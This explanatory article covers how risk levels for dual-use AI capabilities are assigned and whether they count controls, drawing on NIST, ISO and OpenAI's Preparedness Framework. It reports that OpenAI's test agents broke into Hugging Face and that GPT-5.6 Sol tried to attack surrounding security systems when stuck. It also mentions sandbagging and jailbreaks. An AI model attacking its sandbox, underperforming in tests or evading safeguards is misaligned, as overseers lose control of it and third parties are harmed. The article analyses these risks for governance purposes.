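# Dual-use assessment of AI capabilities: how risk levels are assigned and when they count the controls in place

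## What a dual-use rating says

A dual-use rating is a level, such as "low" or "high", that an assessor gives to an AI capability that can be used for both good and harm. Assessors at AI companies, government institutes and research groups often collect their ratings in a register, a table that lists capabilities or risks with a level for each, and usually a trend and a note on controls. A control is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a model's refusal to answer or a bank's fraud department. Developers also call controls "safeguards" or "mitigations".

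A risk level depends on what the assessor counts as well as on the facts about the capability. Two assessors can agree on every fact and still rate the same capability "high" and "low" because only one of them credited the controls in place, or because only one subtracted the harm that people could do without the AI.

### One capability, two kinds of user

The ability to find software vulnerabilities is an example of a dual-use capability. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Defenders and attackers search for vulnerabilities in much the same way, but after finding one, a defender writes a patch and an attacker writes an exploit.

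AI systems already help defenders. IBM's *The front of the cyber kill chain just moved* describes a contest for automated security systems run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Seven teams' systems worked alone for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and wrote 43 working patches. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about.

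Attackers use the same ability. The Hungarian technology site HWSW reported in *AI-jal fejlesztett exploitra bukkant a Google* that criminals had almost certainly used an AI model to find an unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool, so they could get around its two-factor login. Google stopped that operation before it did much damage. Later attacks went further. Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that attackers now run several AI agents together to speed up multi-step break-ins.

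A beneficial use of AI can enable a harmful one, which makes the two hard to separate in a table. For example, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The attackers may not have used AI themselves, since anyone could read about the flaw once it was published.

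*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines dual-use models as large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks which pose a serious risk to security or public safety. One of its examples is automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation. A model meets the definition even if the developer ships it with safeguards, so the "dual-use" label describes what the model could do, regardless of the controls in place. The guideline is still a draft as far as the public record shows, and the last consultation closed on 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

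### Reading a register row

An invented row for this capability might look like this.

| Capability | Beneficial uses | Harmful uses | Severity | Trend | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Developers and security teams find flaws and patch them | Criminals and states find flaws and break into systems | High | Rising | The model refuses to write exploits; only vetted users get the full version; software makers patch quickly |

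The *capability* cell determines how wide a range of abilities the row covers. NIST points out that common website flaws differ greatly in difficulty and impact from flaws in hardened systems such as operating systems and firewalls. A model that finds only common website flaws fits the row's wording just as well as a model that breaks operating systems.

NIST lists beneficial and harmful uses side by side in a table on chemistry and biology. Laboratory assistance, for example, can make experiments more accurate, but it can also lower the expertise that a dangerous experiment requires. NIST rates that capability "High-Impact Dual-Use". It rates help with weaponising an agent "Predominantly Harmful", because such help has very few legitimate applications. Dual use is therefore a matter of degree, and a capability can have entries in both columns even when one kind of use far outweighs the other.

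An assessor can rate a harmful use only with a threat model, which sets out who would use the capability, the steps they would take, and the harm they would cause to a particular target. NIST calls this a "threat profile". One capability can have several threat models. NIST notes that a criminal gang and a nation state might use automated flaw-finding in different ways, and a single severity rating has to cover both.

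Strictly, *severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Assessors also use the severity column for an overall risk level that includes likelihood, and readers can't tell from "High" alone which they meant. The scale is also ordinal, meaning its levels have an order but no defined distances between them.

A *trend* score gives the direction of a risk over time, so it has to track a specific quantity. Security firm Forescout tested 50 AI models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that half could produce working exploits on their own in 2026, whereas 93% of models had failed at developing exploits a year earlier. Ability is clearly rising, but the trend in harm is less clear. Help Net Security reports the main counts from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*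 (2026), a study of public data on flaws and attacks. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, though this may simply mean that defenders are finding more. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, but only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had any known exploitation.

The remaining column, *controls*, causes most of the difficulty. The row lists three controls and rates severity "High", but it doesn't show whether the assessor chose that rating before or after crediting the controls, and real registers differ on this. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, advise that a register should record the scope and assumptions behind its entries, which would make clear whether the rating counts the controls.

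### Three places to put a control

ISO, the international standards body, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", as quoted in *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways. A note in the entry adds that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. Sorting AI controls by where they act is useful because that determines who can remove them. The examples below come mostly from NIST's list of mitigations.

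Some controls are built into the model. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to make it unlearn dangerous knowledge. These controls stay in the model wherever it is run, although anyone who can retrain it may be able to remove its refusals.

Other controls restrict access to the model. A developer can use classifiers to detect and block suspicious requests, suspend accounts, protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, or open access in stages. Anthropic opened access to its Mythos model in stages, starting with eleven leading partners and about forty other selected organisations, mostly ones that work on critical software, according to HWSW. These controls depend on the developer keeping the weights private. NIST warns that once the weights are public, the options for rolling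 back a release are severely limited.

The remaining controls are in society. Software makers patch their products, companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders, and banks filter fraud. These controls work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Ziosi and colleagues sort controls more finely, into data, model, system and ecosystem measures. Here, their data and model measures both count as controls in the model, their system measures mostly as controls around access, and their ecosystem measures as controls in society.

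### Risk before controls, after controls, and compared with what exists

ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of its risk vocabulary, defines risk broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. One of its notes applies well to dual use: a threat to one party may be an opportunity for another. People who work on safety use a narrower meaning. NIST's guideline defines risk as a combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the magnitude of that harm, and the safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues follow defines it in much the same way. A register covers risk in this narrower sense. Where an assessor has numbers for both probability and magnitude, multiplying them gives an expected loss.

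BCMpedia's *Residual Risk* quotes ISO's definition of residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means the steps taken to change a risk. ISO adds that residual risk can include risk that nobody has identified, so an assessor who subtracts the effect of the known controls from the known risks may still underestimate it. For an AI capability, residual risk is the risk that remains given how well the controls actually work, which can be worse than their designers hoped.

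"Inherent risk" basically means the risk before controls, but sources use the term inconsistently. State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* compares management's controls to a water filter, with inherent risk as the water above and residual risk as the smaller pool that collects below. Risktec's *Inherently Confusing*, from a risk consultancy, lists five widely used standards, including ISO 31000, that never mention the concept, and reports that some practitioners count existing controls as part of it. Risky Thinking, a business-continuity site, gives two conflicting meanings: the risk that exists with no controls in place, and the risk that nobody can manage or transfer away. The second is closer to residual risk than to risk before controls. IRMSA's *Inherent Risk*, a critique from a South African risk managers' institute, relays the view that the term's persistent misuse comes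 from "risk illiteracy" in the profession.

The meaning of a dual-use rating depends on which controls the assessor leaves out. NIST's *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry that borrows from a corporate risk framework, leaves out only the direct or focused actions of management. If management means the AI developer, the assessor leaves out refusals and account checks but still counts patches, firewalls and the police. On the "no controls" reading, the assessor leaves out every control and has to estimate losses without any data, because nobody has data on a world where nothing is patched.

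Inherent risk here means the risk there would be if the controls were absent or switched off. It is harder to estimate when the controls are built into the model. A developer can switch off a classifier and test again. Refusal training is harder to undo, though developers can test a version of the model without it. If the developer filtered the training data, no unfiltered version exists unless someone trains a second model. An estimate of inherent risk is only useful if it comes with a list of the controls it excludes.

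Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. NIST's guideline covers only this added risk. Marginal risk is measured against a baseline of the tools, knowledge and defences that exist without the model, including society's controls. Developers don't agree on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. One company can therefore conclude that a model adds a lot of risk while another concludes that the same model adds almost none.

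### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 200 serious attempts a year to break into a certain kind of company, and that each success costs the victim $2m. Without the AI model's help, 3% of attempts succeed. With its help and no controls in place, 5% succeed. The developer then adds controls in the model and on access to it, which block the model's help in 90% of attempts. The success rate for those attempts returns to 3%.

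Without the model, there are 6 successes a year and a loss of $12m. With the model and no controls, there are 10 successes and a loss of $20m. With the controls on, 180 attempts succeed at a rate of 3% and 20 at a rate of 5%, for an average of 6.4 successes (5.4 plus 1.0) and a loss of $12.8m. The model therefore adds $8m to the annual loss without controls and $0.8m with them.

Now give the register some cut-offs, also invented: "low" below $1m a year, "medium" from $1m to $10m, "high" above that.

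| What the assessor counts | Yearly loss | Level |
|---|---|---|
| All such break-ins, no AI model | $12m | High |
| All such break-ins, model unprotected | $20m | High |
| All such break-ins, model with controls | $12.8m | High |
| What the model adds, before controls | $8m | Medium |
| What the model adds, after controls | $0.8m | Low |

"High" and "low" are both correct ratings here for the same model in the same year. Whether the controls look excellent or mediocre also depends on the row, because the $7.2m of loss they remove is 90% of what the model would have added but only 36% of the $20m total. "Residual risk" needs a qualifier too, since an assessor could reasonably use it for the $12.8m of total loss that remains or for the $0.8m that the model still adds.

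The method is close to one that NIST suggests for cyber misuse, in which an assessor estimates the baseline loss from a category of attack and then how much a model would raise it. NIST's example changes the number of attacks instead of the success rate. If a model automates a task that takes 20% of attackers' time, they can in theory make 25% more attempts, which adds a quarter to the baseline risk. The effects of more attempts and a higher success rate multiply, so holding attempts at 200 a year understates the loss. With 250 attempts at a 5% success rate, the loss with the unprotected model would be $25m. NIST also warns that such effects are rarely linear, because each extra target may be harder to break into than the last and cheap attacks may draw in new attackers.

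How inherent risk is defined can matter more than any of this. The $20m figure is the loss without the developer's controls but with society's still in place. If those were removed too, so that no company patched its software or monitored its network, perhaps 40% of attempts would succeed and the loss would be $160m. Hardly any of the increase would have to do with AI.

There are three main views on what a rating should measure. The first is that it should measure the capability without its controls. Developers already do this when they set capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that trigger specified controls when a model reaches them. The second is that a rating should measure the risk that remains after the controls have had their actual effect, because that is the risk people are exposed to. The third is that it should measure the difference a model makes compared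 with what already exists, including benefits such as the flaws that defenders find and patch with the model's help.

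## Rating a capability with its controls left out

An assessor who leaves controls out of a rating asks what a determined attacker could get from a model without the developer's refusals, account checks and monitoring. The developer judges those controls separately.

### Why leave the controls out?

Controls can fail, or may not be switched on at all. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the break-in, but the agents weren't running behind them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the model wasn't being monitored either. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said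 this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A risk rating that assumed OpenAI's usual safeguards would not have applied to this test.

Attackers can also bypass controls. A user with a good jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) avoids the refusals, and someone who steals the weights avoids the account checks too. The model still has the capability in both cases.

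Developers can also plan better when they set levels beforehand, because controls take time to build. If a company has already decided which controls each level requires, its engineers can start building them before the model is finished, and it's harder to weaken the requirements just before a launch. Since the break-in, for example, OpenAI has required a new kind of monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has to show first that a particular training run is dangerous. Constantin estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing.

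The remaining argument is that counting a control is circular when the question is whether the control is needed. In the worked example above, the model added $8m a year to losses without controls (rated "medium") and $0.8m with them (rated "low"). Suppose the company's policy requires controls for "medium" models but not for "low" ones. An assessor who counts the controls rates the model "low", so the company may remove them. The added loss then goes back to $8m, the rating goes back to "medium", and the company has to restore the controls. An assessor who leaves the controls out rates the model "medium" whether or not they are in place.

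### How OpenAI reaches a capability level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy for deciding when a model needs special safeguards. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers only "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that helped ordinary fraudsters steal a few million dollars could stay below every level in the framework.

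OpenAI starts by deciding which capabilities to track. A capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the threat model ends in severe harm as defined above.
4. Net new: the same outcome isn't possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker with existing tools and no frontier AI.
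5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put others, including nuclear capabilities and the ability to act for long periods without human direction, on a research list because their threat models or tests weren't ready.

OpenAI dropped persuasion, which version 1 had covered, from the framework, saying that persuasion risks don't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need solutions at the level of society. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, countered that a need for action by society doesn't excuse OpenAI from acting too. The absence of a persuasion level in OpenAI's reports doesn't mean that OpenAI rated persuasion "low".

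For each tracked area, OpenAI then writes a threat model and derives two capability thresholds from it. "High" means the model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. "Critical" means it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm by a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The thresholds are roughly as follows, where a zero-day exploit is one that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

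| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle for a threat without human help when connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Builds zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
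| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, or makes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Version 1 also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI removed them because they did not affect its decisions, although Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk".

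These are descriptions in words, so OpenAI has to interpret them. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects to the word "automating", since AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. This seems like a gap, because on a literal reading, a model that doubled the output of every skilled attacker but needed a person at each step might not reach High.

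OpenAI then tests for the most that the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. It tests a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which may require making a separate variant. It uses the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks. If OpenAI planned to publish the weights, testers should also retrain the model as an attacker could. Trying to draw out the most a model can do is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may find a better technique after release. A model might also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either finding a way around this or assuming a cautious upper bound.

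OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", on every covered model. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a level. The biological tests, for example, cover five stages from having an idea for a weapon to releasing it, and include questions about fixing laboratory processes that go wrong. If the automated results are unclear, OpenAI can do a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to misuse the model, outside testers or studies in a real laboratory.

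The automated results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deep dive. Under the framework, it judges all the evidence, including how trustworthy the tests were, so it doesn't have to follow the indicative scores mechanically. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without them, though the company's board can reverse those decisions.

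OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, says the group reviews the capabilities report and a separate Safeguards Report. This separation puts the first view into practice, because the group can establish what the model can do before anyone debates how well the refusals work.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds too. Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In comments to NIST on the first draft of its misuse guideline, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples of the same basic procedure. The developer tests a model against levels it has set in advance, and proceeds only if the model lacks the capability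 or the developer has adequate mitigations. The levels are not interchangeable, however. OpenAI uses "critical" for the upper of its two levels, whereas Google DeepMind uses the word in the general name for its thresholds, so a register that lists both needs to quote the definitions.

### The baseline inside the rating

OpenAI's levels leave out its own controls but measure capability against a baseline. The "net new" criterion compares a harm with what people could do using existing tools, and OpenAI gives tools available as of 2021 as its example. The High threshold for biology explicitly compares the help a novice gets from the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A High level in biology therefore partly measures marginal risk.

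OpenAI measures marginal risk against an unusual baseline, the tools of 2021, which stays fixed as newer tools appear. Suppose a rival released a model in 2025 that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and OpenAI built an equally helpful one a year later. OpenAI's model would add very little to the tools of 2026, but it would still be rated High because of what it adds to those of 2021. A fixed baseline stops a series of companies from each calling its model harmless because the previous one was nearly as good. But as 2021 recedes, the level becomes a worse guide to the difference that any single release makes. A separate clause covers rivals' releases and allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards under certain conditions.

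OpenAI's framework leaves the developer's controls out of its ratings, but its thresholds still reflect some of society's controls. The cybersecurity levels refer to "reasonably hardened" and "hardened" targets, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on the patches and defences of the companies under attack. If software makers improved their defences a lot, the same model could drop below a level. The Critical threshold for biology rests partly on the opposite assumption, that society would have few safeguards against a new pathogen.

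OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, but that version can still have other safeguards built in. OpenAI lists filtering the training data and unlearning among its possible safeguards, and a model without refusals still lacks whatever OpenAI filtered out, so the test result includes the filter's effect. This is reasonable if the missing knowledge is hard to restore, but if an attacker could restore it with a few textbooks and some retraining, the assigned risk level would be too low.

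### Turning test scores into a level

Assigning a capability level from test results requires a rule for converting them. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, describes a simple one. The tester sorts tasks by difficulty, runs the model on each task several times because its performance varies, and calculates the success rate at each difficulty. As difficulty increases, the success rate usually starts near 100%, falls somewhere in the middle and ends near zero. The tester chooses a cut-off in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate crosses that cut-off.

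Here are invented results for two models on five levels of difficulty.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 95% | 80% | 30% | 4% |
| B | 70% | 45% | 25% | 12% | 4% |

With a 10% cut-off, both models are at level 4, because that is the hardest level at which each succeeds at least 10% of the time. With a 50% cut-off, A is at level 3 and B is at level 1. A is clearly the stronger model, but a register using the 10% cut-off would show them as equal. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information but still recommends using one, because people often need it to make a decision.

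The right cut-off for the success rate depends on who would use the model, so choosing one means making an assumption about the threat model. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who can retry without penalty has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, if the attempts are independent. If a failed attempt would alert the target, the attacker may get only one try, and a higher cut-off makes more sense.

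To turn Irregular's capability level into a risk level, the assessor needs a threat model that lists the combinations of abilities an attacker would need. An AI model poses the risk if it meets all the minimum requirements in any one combination. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks on its own. A model that can only write convincing fraudulent emails doesn't pose that risk, however good the emails are. The risk changes dramatically if the model also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between computers inside a network. A high score in one ability can therefore indicate little risk until a modest improvement in another completes a combination.

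The conversion also depends on whether the tests measure the right thing. Schuett and colleagues warned NIST that a model could score well on a benchmark about weapons of mass destruction because it had memorised the test. A model may also have a dangerous ability that real users fail to draw out or benefit from. Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers check test results against studies of how much a model helps people, and against what happens after release.

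### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of a model released after such a rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had rated a model at that level. It released Astra two days later.

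The evidence came from automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded in running its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test. In the expert assessments, Astra escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

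This is strong evidence of an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, but it doesn't fully show that the threshold was met. The threshold that best fits OpenAI's summary requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, without human intervention. The successes OpenAI describes in detail involve a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI may well have had more evidence, and it presents the rating as the conclusion of the whole investigation. Outsiders can see that the rating is plausible, but they can't check how OpenAI got from a few systems to "many".

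OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got access to those first, and vetted defenders were due to get it later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk got a version that refused a wider range of requests. OpenAI concluded that these and other safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the condition its framework sets for release.

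The public could learn from the word "Critical" that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance, and that OpenAI had committed to stronger safeguards. That's useful to a hospital or bank deciding how fast to install patches, since other developers may soon build something similar. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, explains the label in these terms and then immediately describes the added protections.

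The label was much less useful for judging how dangerous the released product was. The benchmark results that OpenAI charted came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which most customers don't have. The rating would also have been the same with much weaker safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, but it would still be rated Critical if it had refused only 59%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

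A capability level also doesn't show how a model tends to behave when nobody is trying to misuse it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model stuck on a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra was therefore safer on this measure, although it is more capable and has the more alarming label. The level also stays the same when the developer builds new products on the model. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, its published safety report, on 29 September to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot with the same underlying abilities.

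Astra also reached Critical before the framework was ready for it. In version 2, OpenAI committed to halting development at Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training for two weeks after the break-in, and it delayed a larger training run for future versions until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. On 18 August it announced a rewrite of the framework. Constantin notes that most of the existing framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version. *Path to Astra* uses version 2's two conditions for Critical, so the rating rests on the 2025 text. The post describes many of Astra's safeguards, but it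 doesn't set out a general Critical standard that an outsider could check them against.

### Why not decide on the risk itself?

NIST's first draft proposed that developers estimate the probability and severity of harm and release a model only if the result is low enough. Schuett and colleagues, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, argued against this. They think such limits, which they call "risk thresholds", are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to harm, which is what people ultimately care about. But they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide whether to release a model, and developers can test for capabilities more reliably.

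They propose using both kinds of threshold at different stages. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, works out what level of capability would exceed it, and then tests models against that level. Risk estimates can still be one input to the final decision. They also distinguish capability thresholds, which a developer may cross with adequate mitigations, from "red lines", for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the mitigations. OpenAI's Critical level isn't a red line in this sense, since OpenAI released a Critical model once it was satisfied with the safeguards.

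In the worked example, criminals make 200 attempts a year, each success costs $2m, and 3% succeed without the model. Suppose the developer won't accept more than $10m a year in added losses. Each extra percentage point of success adds two break-ins, or $4m, so the limit is 2.5 points, and a model reaches the capability threshold if it would raise the success rate to 5.5%. The model in the example raises it to 5%, so it is below the threshold.

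But the threshold is only as accurate as the risk estimate behind it. If criminals make 400 attempts a year, the threshold should have been 4.25%, and the same model exceeds it. The uncertainty about risk remains, but it is now in the threshold, where readers of the final rating are less likely to notice it. Schuett and colleagues found no best practices for setting capability thresholds and described what most developers do as "somewhat unstructured".

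Still, there are good reasons to estimate risk early. A company that does so the week before a launch has a strong incentive to estimate low. If it has to set the threshold months earlier, it doesn't yet know which of its models will cross it, and critics have time to challenge the assumptions. The company can also correct the threshold when better data arrives. Schuett and colleagues seem right that a capability test is a better trigger than a fresh risk estimate, as long as the developer publishes the reasoning that links the two.

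### What the circularity argument covers

A capability level is different from a risk level, so it's fair to ask why it should go in a column headed "risk". A model has the same capability on an isolated laboratory computer as on a public website with no safeguards, but the risk is very different. People do confuse the two. When version 2 came out, for example, Fortune wrote about models that presented "critical risk", whereas OpenAI's term is "Critical capability".

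The gap widens as the measure of capability becomes more general. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes safety standards for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity doesn't take into account an attacker, the steps of an attack or its target, so a threshold of this kind can only signal that the safeguards should be checked. That signal may not be very good, since perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step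 reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

Defenders of the first view can answer that they want the rating to trigger safeguards, so it can't count the safeguards it's supposed to trigger. This is correct for deciding whether a model needs controls. But once the developer has chosen the controls, it has to count them when deciding whether to release the model, because it has to judge whether they're good enough. OpenAI does this too, as its advisory group considers the remaining risk before a release.

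The argument also doesn't apply to controls that aren't the developer's to decide. OpenAI can take a bank's fraud department into account without circularity, because OpenAI's rating won't lead the bank to close the department. That's why the cybersecurity thresholds can refer to hardened targets.

Even for the developer's own controls, the reasoning is circular only when one number is used for both decisions. If an assessor reports $8m a year without controls and $0.8m with them, those figures give the company no reason to remove the controls, because the difference between them is the reason to keep the controls. The circularity argument rules out using the second figure alone to decide whether the model needs any protection.

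## Rating the risk that remains after controls

People face an AI system as released, with its controls working as well or as badly as they do in practice. A hospital's exposure to AI-assisted break-ins, for example, depends on how much help attackers can get from the released product, not on what an unprotected version could do in a laboratory. On this view, a decision to release a model must rest on residual risk.

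Anthropic offers one model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic kept the model from general release until those safeguards were ready, and it still offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. A capability rating is the same for both products, so Anthropic needed an estimate of residual risk to decide whether the public could safely use the model with the extra classifiers.

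Residual risk also shows where more work would help. Suppose model A would add $8m a year to losses without controls but adds $0.8m with them, while model B has no controls and adds $3m. B does almost four times as much damage even though A has the more dangerous capability. A regulator with only one inspector should send them to B's developer.

Rating the risk that remains after controls also gives developers credit for those controls. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI points out that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. If a rating measured only capability, a developer could lower the rating only by making the model worse, including for defenders who use it to find and patch flaws.

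### OpenAI's 2023 scorecard

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) planned a scorecard covering cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. Each category would get one score before mitigation and one after, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical.

The two scores led to different decisions, but testers would run the same evaluations for both, on different versions of the model. For the score before mitigation, they would include versions that OpenAI had retrained for a particular kind of misuse. For the score after mitigation, they would test the model with its safeguards on and again look for the worst case.

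| Score | Level | What OpenAI committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Before mitigation | High or critical | Tighten security so that nobody can steal the model |
| After mitigation | Medium or below | May deploy the model |
| After mitigation | High | May develop the model further but not deploy it |
| After mitigation | Critical | Must stop developing the model further, apart from work that makes it safer |

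OpenAI could therefore deploy a model whose cybersecurity risk was rated high before mitigation and medium after it. It would still have to protect the model's weights as it would those of any high-risk model, because a thief could remove the safeguards. Keeping both scores also dealt with the circularity problem, since a lower score after mitigation didn't replace the score that had made the mitigations necessary.

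The weakness was that OpenAI scored models after mitigation using levels defined by capability. Medium in cybersecurity, for example, meant that the model made skilled attackers much more productive, perhaps by halving the time they needed for key tasks. High meant that it could develop valuable exploits against hardened targets by itself. A model that refuses the tester's requests because of its safeguards gets the same score as one that lacks the ability, even though an attacker who later finds a new jailbreak gets the full ability.

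The tests also couldn't measure the effect of controls outside the model. OpenAI suggested that releasing a model only to trusted parties could count as a mitigation, but restricting access doesn't change the model's benchmark score.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and dropped the score after mitigation. Its Safety Advisory Group still assesses residual risk but no longer assigns it a level. Instead, the group can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions for release. This is a better way to judge safeguards, but readers can no longer see roughly how much risk OpenAI thinks is left, as they could from "high before, medium after". From a finding of "sufficient", they learn only that OpenAI considers the remaining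 risk low enough.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 used levels closer to the 2023 design. Meta committed not to release a "high" risk model until mitigations reduced the risk to "moderate". It defined those levels by how much a model would help someone carry out a specific threat scenario, so they were closer to risk levels than OpenAI's had been.

### The Safeguards Report

OpenAI now records its reasoning about residual risk in a Safeguards Report. Staff first identify the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm. They choose safeguards for each one, decide how to measure each safeguard, and set an efficacy threshold it must meet. The report then gives the measured efficacy, an assessment of the residual risk, and any important limitations.

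The rows below use examples from OpenAI's appendix on safeguards.

| Path to harm | Control | Possible measure of efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets around the model's refusals | Training against jailbreaks | How often expert attackers succeed with given resources |
| A user gets harmful help that the model should have refused | Automated monitoring and human review | Share of harmful requests detected, and time taken to fix a known jailbreak |
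| A banned user comes back | Identity checks | How many accounts testers can open without detection |
| The model does harm on its own initiative | Monitors that check an agent's actions | Share of harmful actions caught when testers train an agent to misbehave |

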